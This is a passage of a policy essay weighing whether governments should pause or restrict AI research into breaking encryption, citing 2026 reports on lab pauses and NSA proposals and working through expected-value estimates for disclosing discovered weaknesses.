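A government can also try to prevent dangerous discoveries instead of controlling who hears about them. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work after the laboratories said they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and that the NSA might require security clearances and a first look at findings. The proposed rules would also make it harder for commercial users to use AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The NSA has disputed the reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

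*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many others agree with her. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that both large companies and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security.

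The main objection to Goldwasser's argument is that an adversary could steal the result. A pause would slow an adversary that plans to do this, as American officials feared China might, but not one that works independently. Suppose a hostile service would need three years to find the result alone, but has a 30% chance of stealing it after one year if American laboratories find it now. The research then brings the service's attack forward by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 years on average, and gives defenders a warning up to three years earlier. On these numbers Goldwasser is right, but she would be wrong if theft were nearly certain and defenders needed several years to migrate. Even then, better security at the laboratories would be worth trying before a pause.

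A rule giving the NSA the first look at findings raises a different problem, because the agency would learn of each weakness before anyone who needed to fix it and would have the same mixed interests as in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

### The numbers that are hardest to estimate

The benefit to defenders is usually the easiest input to estimate, because operators can say how long a migration will take and what it will cost. Analysts can estimate some of the damage from past attacks, but they have no such record for a rare catastrophe.

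It is much harder to estimate how soon a hostile recipient would have succeeded alone. In the first example, this estimate alone moved the threshold from 25% to 57%, and the adversary holds most of the evidence for it. A foreign service that had already broken the 256-bit curves would have strong reason to hide it.

The chance of hostility is also hard to judge, particularly when a hostile recipient is trying to look honest. The discloser often has a stake in the decision. A company that wants attention may overestimate the benefit of a warning, while an agency that exploits a flaw may persuade itself that nobody else will find it. People with nothing to gain should make the estimates, or at least check them.

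A discloser may not need precise numbers. In the first example, sharing passes the basic test for any chance of hostility between 5% and 20% and any time saved between six months and two years, so only the value of waiting is left to consider. If the chance of hostility is 40%, sharing passes only if it saves the recipient less than a year, so the laboratory should focus on finding out how close the recipient already is.
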